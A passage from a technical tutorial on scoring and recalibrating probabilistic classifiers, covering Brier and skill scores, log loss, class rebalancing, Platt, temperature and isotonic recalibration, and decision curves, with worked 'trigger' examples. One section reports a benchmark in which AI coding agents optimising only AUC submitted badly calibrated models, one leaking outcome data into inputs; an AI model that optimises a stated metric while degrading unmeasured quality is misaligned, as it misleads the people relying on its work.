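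The raw score therefore means little without a reference. The usual one is the score for always predicting the base rate, π(1 − π), which is the lowest that any constant prediction can achieve. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over it:

**BSS = 1 − BS / [π(1 − π)] = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty.**

A perfect score is 1, and 0 means no better than the base rate.

| Trigger | Brier score | Skill score |
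|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 0.0141 | 0.28 |
| Always predicts 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.0200 | −0.02 |
| Predicts 1 at random for 2% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.0392 | −1 |
| Trigger B | 0.0958 | −3.89 |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.2500 | −11.8 |

Trigger B's negative skill score means that its probabilities, without recalibration, are worse than always predicting the base rate. Recalibration would raise the skill score to 0.28, so the trigger can still be useful.

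Several predictions in the table have no skill, yet their scores differ. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that this is unavoidable, because no proper score that averages over cases can give all constant predictions the same expected value. A positive skill score against a weak reference is therefore weak evidence of skill, and they recommend comparing a forecast with the best unskilled one. They also note that the skill score is proper only in the limit of large samples when the base rate comes from the test set, as it usually does.

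The base rate may be too easy a reference. Siegert gives an example with forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a related score for continuous quantities. The resolution of the forecasts was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-term distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature. For a desktop assistant, a comparable reference might be a separate base rate for each application, or a rule that predicts from whether the user needed help a minute ago, and a trigger that can't beat such a rule is not worth the computing time.

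Easy negative cases barely change the skill score. Adding the 9,800 negative cases from the user's lunch break, all scored at 0.001, halves trigger A's Brier score from 0.0141 to 0.0071. But the reference score also falls, from 0.0196 to 0.0100, so the skill score only rises from 0.28 to 0.29.

### Scoring each class separately

Because 98% of opportunities are negative cases, they might seem to drown out the rest. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, argued that classifiers trained on such data systematically underestimate the probabilities of rare-class cases even when calibration looks good overall. Their class-by-class version of the Brier score, also known as the stratified Brier score, averages the squared errors separately over positive and negative cases:

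| Trigger | Positive cases | Negative cases | All cases | Mean of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 0.56 | 0.003 | 0.0141 | 0.282 |
| Trigger B | 0.16 | 0.094 | 0.0958 | 0.128 |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always predicts 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.480 |

Trigger A's 0.56 is useful because it reflects how nearly half of the positive cases get scores of 0.05 or less, which isn't apparent from the overall figure of 0.0141. But like calibration errors computed separately for each class, the 0.56 isn't evidence that the scores are wrong.

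Averaging the two classes' Brier scores equally is misleading. It ranks trigger B far above trigger A, even though all of B's probabilities are wrong, and it ranks a constant prediction of 0.5 above A too.

The reason lies in the weights. Averaging the classes equally gives each positive case 49 times the weight of a negative one. For an opportunity with true probability p, the report that minimises the weighted error is then no longer p but the s that satisfies

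s / (1 − s) = 49 × p / (1 − p).

These are trigger B's scores, so no other scores for the same three groups could get a lower average than B's 0.128. The equal average is a proper score when half of all opportunities call for action. More generally, Ferrer writes the Brier score with the class shares as explicit weights, which an evaluator can set to the shares expected in use. This reweighting is correct when the test set's base rate differs from that of the real stream. But if the real base rate is 2%, weighting the classes as if it were 50% rewards a trigger for giving scores that are too high.

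The class-by-class score can also change with the base rate alone. *Prediction error of the reference model in each class* (Więckowska, Kubiak and Guzik, 2025) plots this score for a reference model as the share of events rises from 1% to 99%. Over that range, the score on positive cases for a trigger that always predicts the base rate would fall from 0.98 to 0.0001, even though the trigger cannot tell one case from another.

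### Common misreadings

Hoessly lists five misconceptions about the Brier score in medical research, and all of them can mislead someone evaluating a trigger.

Even a model that predicts the true probabilities exactly has an expected Brier score above 0 if those probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Its expected score is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability for each case. In Hoessly's simulation with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.167. A model scores exactly 0 only if every prediction is 0 or 1 and every one is right. For a classifier that decides when an AI system should act, a score of 0 more likely means that the label has leaked into the input than that the developers have solved the problem.

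Comparing Brier scores from different datasets can also mislead. Hoessly simulated outcomes from two models fitted to US health survey data, one for osteoporosis, which 7% of people had, and one for smoking, at 26%. Smoking predictions that matched the true probabilities scored 0.168, worse than the 0.064 for osteoporosis predictions that were all 0.1 too high. The problem can remain when the base rates match. With half the cases positive in both datasets, flawed predictions scored 0.179 where the true probabilities were evenly spread, and perfect ones scored 0.200 where the true probabilities were closer to one half. Dividing by the base-rate reference would keep that order, so skill scores from different streams can mislead as well.

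A low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration either. If trigger A scored its top group at 0.95 instead of 0.53, its Brier score would rise to 0.0176, still below the 0.0196 of the perfectly calibrated constant prediction. ECE also understates this error. The Brier score doesn't show the direction of errors either. Adding 0.1 to every prediction makes a system act too often overall, while moving each prediction up or down by 0.1 at random does not. When Hoessly tested both changes, each raised the median Brier score from 0.166 to 0.176.

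The remaining two misconceptions concern the reference π(1 − π). A model that scores close to it can still be useful. Perfect osteoporosis predictions beat it by only 0.011, because most people's true risk is close to the average. Trigger A beats it by only 0.0055, yet it picks out 200 opportunities of which more than half call for action. A score above the reference can also be due to chance. In Hoessly's simulations with true probabilities between 0 and 0.2 and samples of 300, perfect predictions scored worse than the reference 6% of the time. Trigger A would score worse than the reference in about one in eight samples of 300, because such a sample contains only about six opportunities from the top group, and in 1–2% of samples of 1,000.

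Even on the same data, the less useful prediction can have the lower Brier score. Hoessly borrows an example in which an event has a true probability of 10%. Predicting 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and predicting 25% has one of 0.1125. If the threshold for acting is 5%, however, predicting 25% leads to the right decision and predicting 0% leads to the wrong one. Propriety guarantees only that the true probability has the best expected score. It doesn't guarantee that the better-scoring of two wrong probabilities does less harm at a particular threshold, because the Brier score averages over all thresholds.

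### Log loss

The main alternative is log loss, also called cross-entropy or the logarithmic score, which developers often minimise when they train a classifier. The loss is −log s for a positive case and −log(1 − s) for a negative one. Log loss is also strictly proper, and Siegert's subtraction splits it into the same three parts. With natural logarithms, trigger A scores 0.061, the constant base rate 0.098 and trigger B 0.361, the same order as with the Brier score.

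Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A single case can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, but log loss grows without limit as the score of a positive case approaches 0. A trigger that always predicts 0 has a Brier score of 0.0200, close to the 0.0196 from always predicting the base rate, even though its log loss is infinite. Ferrer considers the unlimited penalty an advantage where extreme errors have extreme consequences, since a system that ever gives a malignant tumour a probability of exactly 0 should probably not be in use.

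Others find an infinite penalty unacceptable, and it can make comparisons useless. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 17 sets of forecasts for strong solar flares, which occurred on 3.5% of the 431 days tested. One set, which contained only the probabilities 0 and 1, had by far the best Brier score but an infinite log loss. Software often avoids infinity by replacing 0 with a tiny number, but the log loss then depends on the number chosen. The trigger that always predicts 0 would have a log loss of 0.18 if 0 were replaced with one in ten thousand, and 0.28 if it were replaced with one in a million.

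Log loss is more informative than the Brier score when the threshold is very low. Suppose a safety filter should block requests with at least a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, but it gives a score of 0.01% to requests whose true chance is 1%. It lets these requests through when it should block them. This error adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier score, which would be hard to notice in any test set. It adds 0.036 to their expected log loss, raising it from 0.056 to 0.092.

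## Rebalanced training data, changed base rates and recalibration

Trigger B's scores are too high because its developers trained it on data in which half the cases were positive. Developers often rebalance training data when few cases call for action, because a classifier trained on the original data rarely gives a score above 0.5. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) reports simulations with a base rate of 1% in which ordinary logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 typically caught none of the positive cases.

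There are four common ways to rebalance:

- Random undersampling discards negative cases until the classes are the same size.
- Random oversampling repeats positive cases.
- SMOTE creates artificial positive cases. It takes a positive case x_i, picks one of its nearest positive neighbours x_j (usually from the closest five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between them: x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1.
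- Class weights leave the data alone but make errors on positive cases count for more during training.

SMOTE is especially popular. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues counted more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper introducing it, half of them outside computer science (*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, 2026).

### Why rebalancing inflates probabilities

Suppose that developers keep all 200 positive cases from the running example and a random 200 of the 9,800 negative ones. On average, one in 49 negative cases remains in each group:

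| Positive cases | Negative cases | Share positive | Negative cases kept | Share positive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 8,756 | 0.5% | 178.7 | 19.8% |
| 50 | 950 | 5% | 19.4 | 72.1% |
| 106 | 94 | 53% | 1.9 | 98.2% |

The last column contains the scores of trigger B, which is perfectly calibrated for the rebalanced data but not for the stream of opportunities it will receive in use.

Bayes' rule shows why the same thing happens to every case. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be how common the input x is among positive and negative cases, and π the base rate. Then the odds that a case with input x is positive are

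**p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × f₁(x) / f₀(x).**

Random undersampling or oversampling changes only the first factor, from 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49 to 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which multiplies the odds of every case by 49. The cases stay in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. Giving each positive case 49 times the weight has the same effect in theory.

Rebalancing also changes what a threshold means. When trigger B gives a score of 0.5, the true probability is 2% (odds of 1/49). A system that uses trigger B with a threshold of 0.5 would act 1,200 times, compared with 200 times for trigger A. By the cost rule, acting at 2% treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a needless action. The developers may never have intended that trade-off, which follows entirely from the ratio of classes in the training data.

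### Dividing the odds back

If developers know both base rates, they can undo the inflation. Let q be the classifier's score, π_train the base rate in the training data and π_use the base rate in use. Then

**p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)].**

For trigger B, this means dividing the odds by 49. A score of 0.721 has odds of 2.58, and dividing by 49 gives odds of 0.053, or a probability of 0.05. The same correction also recovers trigger A's scores for the other two groups. Developers can instead leave the scores unchanged and convert the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 has odds of 1/9, and multiplying by 49 gives odds of 5.44, so the system should act when trigger B's score reaches 0.845.

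In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. For models trained on balanced data, the corrected scores were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

The correction is exact only if f₁ and f₀, the distributions of inputs within each class, are the same in training and in use. Random undersampling and oversampling meet this condition on average. SMOTE does not, because it adds artificial cases that lie between real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the correction to boosted decision trees trained with SMOTE on five datasets. Mean ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and ECE on one dataset rose from 0.035 to 0.082. SMOTE had probably inflated these models' scores by much less than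 the formula assumes, so the correction made the scores too low.

### When the base rate changes after training

The same formula applies when a trigger moves to a setting with a different base rate. Suppose the assistant in the running example now serves beginners, who need help at 10% of opportunities instead of 2%. If the score distributions within each class stay the same, the odds that help is needed rise by a factor of 5.4 for every case. In trigger A's middle group, 22% of opportunities are now positive, but trigger A still gives them a score of 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 the system wrongly stays silent. Trigger A was perfectly calibrated before the move, and its AUC would still be 0.861 afterward.

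Developers can estimate the new base rate without labels if they know the true and false positive rates. The share of opportunities at which a system acts is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, so

π = (share of actions − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With trigger A and a threshold of 0.05, the share of actions would rise from 12% to 17.4% among the beginners. The formula then gives (0.174 − 0.107) / (0.78 − 0.107), or about 10%.

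The base rate can also rise because the user takes on harder work. Suppose 1,000 opportunities fall into the top group instead of 200, and the lowest group shrinks to 8,000. The base rate rises to 6.2%, but 53% of opportunities in the top group still call for action. Trigger A's scores remain correct, and applying the correction would wrongly raise the top score from 0.53 to 0.79. Estimating the base rate from the share of actions would also fail, giving 14% instead of 6.2%.

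Developers therefore need to find out what has changed before they correct anything. Here, they could tell by labelling a sample of recent opportunities from the middle group, since 22% of these are positive in the beginners case and 5% in the harder-work case.

### What the resampling studies found

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, between 3 and 24 input variables, and 2,500 or 5,000 training cases. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and tested logistic regression models on 100,000 new cases. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every log-odds so that the average predicted probability matches the observed event rate. For trigger B, this intercept is −ln 49 = −3.89.

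With undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the median intercept was −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The odds argument predicts −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8. Without rebalancing, median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also used data from 3,369 women to build models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary models caught about 30% of malignant tumours. Rebalancing the training data raised this to around 70%, and so did lowering the ordinary models' threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. But when doctors choose a threshold of 0.3 or higher, acting on the rebalanced models' inflated probabilities would do more harm than treating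 no one.

Logistic regression is a simple model, so Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the comparison of training with and without rebalancing for six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost. They simulated 18 scenarios with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. In every scenario, models trained without rebalancing were on average at least as well calibrated as the rebalanced ones. At a 2% base rate, rebalancing raised the median Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19.

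Real data give a similar picture. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. In most of the tasks, the intercept after undersampling is close to the one that the odds argument predicts:

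| Outcome | Share positive | AUC, original → undersampled | Brier score, original → undersampled | Intercept after undersampling | Predicted intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes (XGBoost) | 4.0% | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.027 → 0.184 | −3.42 | −3.18 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.089 → 0.212 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.098 → 0.183 | −1.83 | −1.82 |
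| Survival of sepsis | 92.6% | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.067 → 0.226 | +2.54 | +2.53 |

Most cases in the sepsis data are positive (the patient survived), so rebalancing made the predicted probabilities of survival too low instead of too high. For undiagnosed diabetes, always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.038, far better than the undersampled model's 0.184.

Rebalancing affects some models less than others. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a 2% event rate, random forests and XGBoost kept a Brier score of 0.02 after oversampling. In Liu's tests, SMOTE raised mean ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061, and class weights raised it to 0.058. This is probably because deep decision trees fit their training cases almost perfectly, so repeating a case or giving it more weight changes little. But developers can't rely on this, because when Carriero and colleagues tested random forests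 on real intensive-care patients, the oversampled version overestimated the risk of death.

Undersampling harmed calibration the most in Liu's tests. On a dataset with 34 positive cases out of 2,417, it raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on an equally small sample had an ECE of 0.397. But the control sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of balancing. Balancing alone could explain an error this large, because a model with no skill would learn to predict 0.5 every time on balanced data, giving an ECE of about 0.49 at this dataset's base rate.

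### Three ways to recalibrate

When the odds correction doesn't apply, developers can fit a correction to labelled cases. These cases should come from the real stream, at the real base rate, and must not have been used to train the classifier. The three usual methods differ in what they can change.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression to the classifier's output. One version works on the log-odds of the score, z = ln[s / (1 − s)]:

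1. Convert each held-out score to its log-odds z.
2. Find the numbers a and b for which the new log-odds, a + bz, give the lowest log loss on the held-out cases.
3. Convert every future score in the same way.

Adding *a* shifts all the probabilities up or down, and multiplying by *b* spreads them out or moves them closer together. For trigger B, the best values are *a* = −3.89 and *b* = 1, which turn it into trigger A. The ranking stays the same as long as *b* is positive.

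**Temperature scaling** has only one number to fit, the temperature T:

1. Convert each held-out score to its log-odds z.
2. Find the T for which z / T gives the lowest log loss.
3. Divide the log-odds of every future score by T.

A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Neither changes their ranking. Temperature scaling works well for a classifier that is too confident in both directions, but it can't repair a shifted base rate. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature, and no other score can cross it.

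Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, but calibrating trigger B's middle group would require moving its score from 0.721 to 0.05. The best temperature for trigger B is about 0.62, which changes its three scores from 0.198, 0.721 and 0.982 to 0.095, 0.821 and 0.998. ECE falls from 0.246 to 0.166 because the large lowest group improves, but the scores of the two groups most likely to need action move further from their true rates. The same limit applies to the desktop assistant's trigger, which its developers temperature-scaled.

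**Isotonic regression** uses the same procedure as CORP. It merges neighbouring held-out cases into groups until the observed frequency never falls as the score rises, then uses the groups' frequencies to convert future scores into probabilities.

Six held-out cases are enough to show the result:

| Original score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
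| New score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it creates ties. New cases that originally scored 0.3 and 0.6 now both get 0.33, so no threshold can separate them, and AUC can fall. The new scores of exactly 0 and 1 can also make log loss infinite. These problems shrink with more held-out cases because the steps become finer.

With plenty of held-out data, the methods would have these effects on trigger B:

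| Method | Effect on ranking | Trigger B's ECE afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the odds by 49 | None | 0 |
| Platt scaling | None if b is positive | 0 |
| Temperature scaling | None | 0.166 |
| Isotonic regression | Can create ties | 0 |

In Liu's tests, the odds correction failed for the boosted trees trained with SMOTE, but isotonic regression lowered their ECE from 0.090 to 0.026. Their AUC also fell, from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because Liu set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration. Averaged over both types of model, SMOTE followed by Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.021, compared with 0.052 for ordinary training. Liu did not recalibrate the ordinary models, though, so this comparison is evidence for recalibration and not for SMOTE.

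Carriero and colleagues, by contrast, report that recalibration often failed to repair rebalanced models. But they adjusted only the intercept, a, and kept the slope, b, at 1. Oversampling and SMOTE often make probabilities too extreme as well as too high, and correcting the extremeness requires changing b. Platt scaling fits both a and b, so it might have worked better.

Recalibration also needs enough positive cases. If the held-out set contains only 20, the estimated base rate has a standard error of about 22% of its value, and that uncertainty carries over to every recalibrated probability. Isotonic regression needs more data than the other methods because it estimates a separate frequency for each step.

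### AI agents that build models for a single metric

Developers who choose a model by AUC alone have no incentive to keep it calibrated. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents as the developers. It has 15 medical prediction tasks drawn from 10 datasets, with outcomes such as death in intensive care, the onset of sepsis and cancer survival. An agent gets labelled training data, a description of the task and a primary metric, which is AUC or a similar ranking measure for most tasks. It then has 12 hours to write code, train models and submit predictions for test patients whose outcomes it can't see.

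Zhou and colleagues tested four agents, all running on the language model Qwen3.8 Flash, three times on each task. Codex is a general coding agent. Autoresearch is Codex with instructions to try one change at a time and keep it only if the primary metric improves on validation data. AIDE and AI Scientist v2 search through trees of candidate programs. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained simple models with fixed settings:

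| System | Primary score (0 to 1) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline models | 0.487 | 0.027 |
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 |
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.072 |

Codex and Autoresearch beat the baselines on the primary score, but their expected calibration error was about three times that of the baselines. AI Scientist v2 scored lowest, mostly because 12 of its 45 submissions were invalid. Excluding those, it scored 0.467.

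Two practices explain most of the calibration gap between the agents and the baselines. The first occurred in 14% of valid runs, where the agent averaged the ranks that several models gave each patient and submitted the averages as probabilities. These runs account for 75% of the total gap in ECE. Ranks work well for AUC, but they are spread from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5 whatever the base rate. When the task was to predict whether patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days, about 11% of cases were positive, so ranks must have an ECE of at least 0.39. Codex's average ECE on this task was 0.133, and the variation between its runs implies that one scored near 0.39 and two near 0.005.

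The other habit was rebalancing the classes without recalibrating. A further 9% of valid runs did this, and they account for 18% of the gap. Their mean ECE was 0.160, compared with 0.008 for runs that rebalanced and then recalibrated. The agents chose whether to recalibrate, so the two groups may also differ in other ways, but the odds argument predicts a large difference in ECE.

The primary score did not reflect differences in calibration. On the diabetes task, one submission from Codex had an AUC of 0.670 and an ECE of 0.006, while one from AI Scientist v2 had an AUC of 0.671 and an ECE of 0.154.

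Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the agents would do better if the task description asked for calibration. They ran the diabetes task with two other objectives, the Brier score and a combination of AUC and ECE, and compared the results with the original runs. Each objective had 11 valid runs:

| Stated objective | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Runs with an explicit recalibration step |
|---|---|---|---|
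| AUC | 0.676 | 0.172 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.640 | 0.061 | 6 |
| AUC and ECE | 0.683 | 0.016 | 10 |

Including ECE in the objective cut the mean ECE by 91% at a similar AUC. No agent then submitted ranks as probabilities or rebalanced the training data without recalibrating. The improvement varied widely between agents. AIDE's mean ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.022, whereas Autoresearch already had an ECE of 0.005 when AUC was its only objective.

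The Brier score looks like a worse objective only because of two failed runs. In one, AIDE used patient information that was missing from the test data. In the other, AI Scientist v2 used SMOTE without recalibrating and had an AUC of 0.404 and an ECE of 0.525. The other nine runs had a mean AUC of 0.688 and a mean ECE of 0.005, as good as any result in the experiment.

Two runs remained poorly calibrated even though the agents had used isotonic regression. In one, AI Scientist v2 had let the outcome leak into an input variable. The model's predictions therefore looked much better on the recalibration data than they would on new patients, and the isotonic regression learned the wrong correction. The ECE on the test data was 0.071.

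This experiment covers a single task, and the size of the problem depends on the language model. When Zhou and colleagues ran Codex with Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 15 tasks, its mean ECE was 0.029, almost the same as the baselines' 0.027, and its primary score was 0.520. Some models evidently calibrate their work without being prompted to, but a developer can't tell which ones from the primary score alone.

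### When rebalancing helps

The best argument for rebalancing is that some algorithms learn to rank better from balanced data. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, who tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the mean AUC of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations at a base rate of 2%, rebalancing also improved the AUC of support vector machines and random forests, though it lowered that of XGBoost.

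These gains mostly disappear with stronger models. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE beat ordinary training in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that combines the true positive and true negative rates at a fixed threshold. It won only 49.7% of comparisons on AUC and 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve, and it raised the Brier score in 470 of 636 comparisons. For random forests and boosted trees, choosing a better threshold without resampling improved the combined measure more than SMOTE did. SMOTE also lowered the AUC of TabPFN, a recent model pretrained on millions of artificial tables, by a median of 0.017.

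Another argument for rebalancing is Wallace and Dahabreh's claim that ordinary classifiers underestimate the probability of rare positive cases. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), their remedy averages many models calibrated on balanced samples. The evidence for it is a lower Brier score among positive cases, but Van den Goorbergh and colleagues object that this means only that those cases get scores closer to 1, as they do with trigger B.

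Andersen and colleagues predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million readings, 1.85% of them positive. Undersampling the negative readings raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. It also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118, but much of that increase probably comes from inflated predicted odds, which recalibration could correct. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the undersampled model may still be worse for a hospital that can respond only to the highest scores. With millions of negative cases, undersampling also greatly reduces the computation needed for training, which can justify it even when AUC stays the same.

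To find out whether rebalancing helps a particular trigger, developers can train it with and without rebalancing, recalibrate both versions on the same held-out cases and compare them on test data with the real base rate. They need to split the data before they oversample, because otherwise copies of test cases, or artificial cases built from them, end up in the training data and inflate the results. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE make this mistake. They also describe a 2021 review of more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect scores for predicting premature birth. Those scores fell sharply once the reviewers split the data first.

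## Choosing a metric by the costs of acting wrongly

Developers who know how much worse a miss is than a needless action can compare triggers by their total cost. Suppose a miss is as bad as nine needless actions, so the threshold is 0.1. With one needless action as the unit, the 10,000 opportunities of the running example cost:

| Policy | Needless actions | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
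| Trigger A | 94 | 94 | 94 + 9 × 94 = 940 |
| Never act | 0 | 200 | 9 × 200 = 1,800 |
| Trigger B | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |

Trigger A costs about half as much as having no assistant. Trigger B has the same AUC but costs more than five times as much as having no assistant, because it makes the system act at every opportunity.

### Net benefit and the decision curve

Total cost grows with the size of the test set. Net benefit expresses the same comparison per opportunity, counted in positive cases:

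**net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t),**

where n is the number of opportunities and t is the threshold. The factor t / (1 − t) is the harm of a needless action as a fraction of the harm of a miss. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, call this an exchange rate. At a threshold of 0.1 it is 1/9, so nine needless actions cancel out one needed action.

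Trigger A's net benefit is 0.0106 − 0.0094 / 9 = 0.0096, the same as catching 96 of the 200 positive cases with no needless actions. Trigger B's is 0.02 − 0.98 / 9 = −0.089. Never acting scores 0, and a perfect trigger scores 0.02, the base rate. Ranking triggers by net benefit always gives the same order as ranking them by total cost. Measured in needless actions, trigger A's total cost is 940 and never acting's is 1,800. The difference of 860 is worth 95.6 misses, or 0.0096 per opportunity.

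The costs are rarely known exactly, so in 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold. The resulting decision curve also includes lines for always acting and never acting. These are the values for the running example, multiplied by 10,000:

| Threshold | Needless actions as bad as one miss | Trigger A | Trigger B | Always act | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 145 | 101 | 101 | 0 |
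| 0.1 | 9 | 96 | −889 | −889 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 75 | −192 | −3,067 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | −888 | −9,600 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0 | −176 | −29,200 | 0 |

Trigger A does at least as well as always acting and never acting at every threshold. Trigger B never beats the better of those two policies. At thresholds below 0.02 it is equivalent to always acting, and from 0.02 up to its highest score it does worse than never acting.

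A decision curve is useful only over thresholds that someone might choose. For ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries settled on a range from 5% to 40%, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. At 10%, the model flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of 0.43. The gap is small because about half of the tumours were malignant and, at this threshold, a miss counts nine times as much as an unnecessary operation. Compared with surgery for everyone, using the model would spare 296 women an unnecessary operation, enough to offset about 33 misses, but would miss 20 cancers.

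Net benefit takes a trigger's stated probabilities at face value. A related measure, expected cost, uses whichever threshold minimises the total cost, given the costs of the two kinds of error. By that measure trigger B is as good as trigger A, since raising its threshold to 0.845 reduces its cost to 940. For ADNEX, which underestimates risk, the best threshold is 6% instead of 10%. Expected cost is the fairer measure if developers will tune the threshold on labelled data from the real stream, but if they will simply set it to 0.1, net benefit better reflects how the trigger will perform.

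### The Brier score as an average over all thresholds

As before, the costs are scaled so that a needless action costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, and the system acts when the score is at least c. If nobody knows the costs when the trigger is tested, one option is to treat every c between 0 and 1 as equally likely and average the cost.

Take a single case with score s. If it is negative, the system acts needlessly whenever c is at most s, and pays c each time. If it is positive, the system misses it whenever c is above s, and pays 1 − c. The averages are

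negative case: ∫₀ˢ c dc = s² / 2

positive case: ∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)² / 2.

Each is half the squared error, so over a whole test set

**average cost = Brier score / 2.**

For trigger A this is 0.0141 / 2, or about 0.0071 per opportunity.

Published accounts differ on the factor of one half. Flores and colleagues state that the Brier score equals the average cost, but their proof shows that it equals twice the average cost. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) correctly equates the Brier score with the average cost, because it scales the costs of the two kinds of error to add up to two on average instead of one. The factor can't change which trigger ranks best, but it matters when converting a Brier score into minutes or dollars.

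The Brier score weights every threshold c equally, which is a strong assumption. Almost a third of trigger A's score comes from thresholds above 0.53, where a needless action is worse than a miss and the system never acts. Thresholds below 0.1 contribute only 11%. For a safety filter that should block anything with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, nearly all of the score comes from trade-offs its developers would never make.

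Log loss is the same kind of average with different weights. Dividing the cost at each c by c(1 − c) before integrating gives −log(1 − s) for a negative case and −log s for a positive one. This spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of c, so thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 count about as much as those from 0.1 to 0.53. Log loss therefore responds to errors in very low scores that barely affect the Brier score.

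### AUC as an average over the trigger's own scores

AUC can also be written as an average cost, provided the trigger is calibrated. The weights then come from the trigger. Pick an opportunity at random, use its score as c, and work out the cost per opportunity of a system with that threshold:

c × (1 − π) × P(S⁻ ≥ c) + (1 − c) × π × P(S⁺ < c),

where π is the base rate and S⁻ and S⁺ are the scores of a random negative and a random positive case.

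Calibration makes the average easy to find. Of the opportunities with score c, a share c are positive. The first term therefore averages to the chance that the opportunity picked is positive and a second, randomly picked one is a negative case that scores at least as high. The second term averages to the chance that the first pick is negative and the second is a positive case that scores lower. Both describe a wrongly ordered pair. Together, with ties shared between them, they come to 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), so

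**AUC = 1 − average cost / [2π(1 − π)].**

Trigger A confirms the formula:

| c | Share of opportunities with this score | Cost per opportunity at this c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88% | 0.0049 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.0094 |
| 0.53 | 2% | 0.0094 |

The weighted average is 0.00544. Dividing it by 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392 gives 0.139, and subtracting that from 1 gives the AUC of 0.861. Under this interpretation, 88% of the weight in trigger A's AUC falls on the assumption that a miss is 199 times as bad as a needless action. That ratio comes from the trigger's lowest score, which is also its most common, and not from a choice the developers made.

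### Hand's objection and the H-measure

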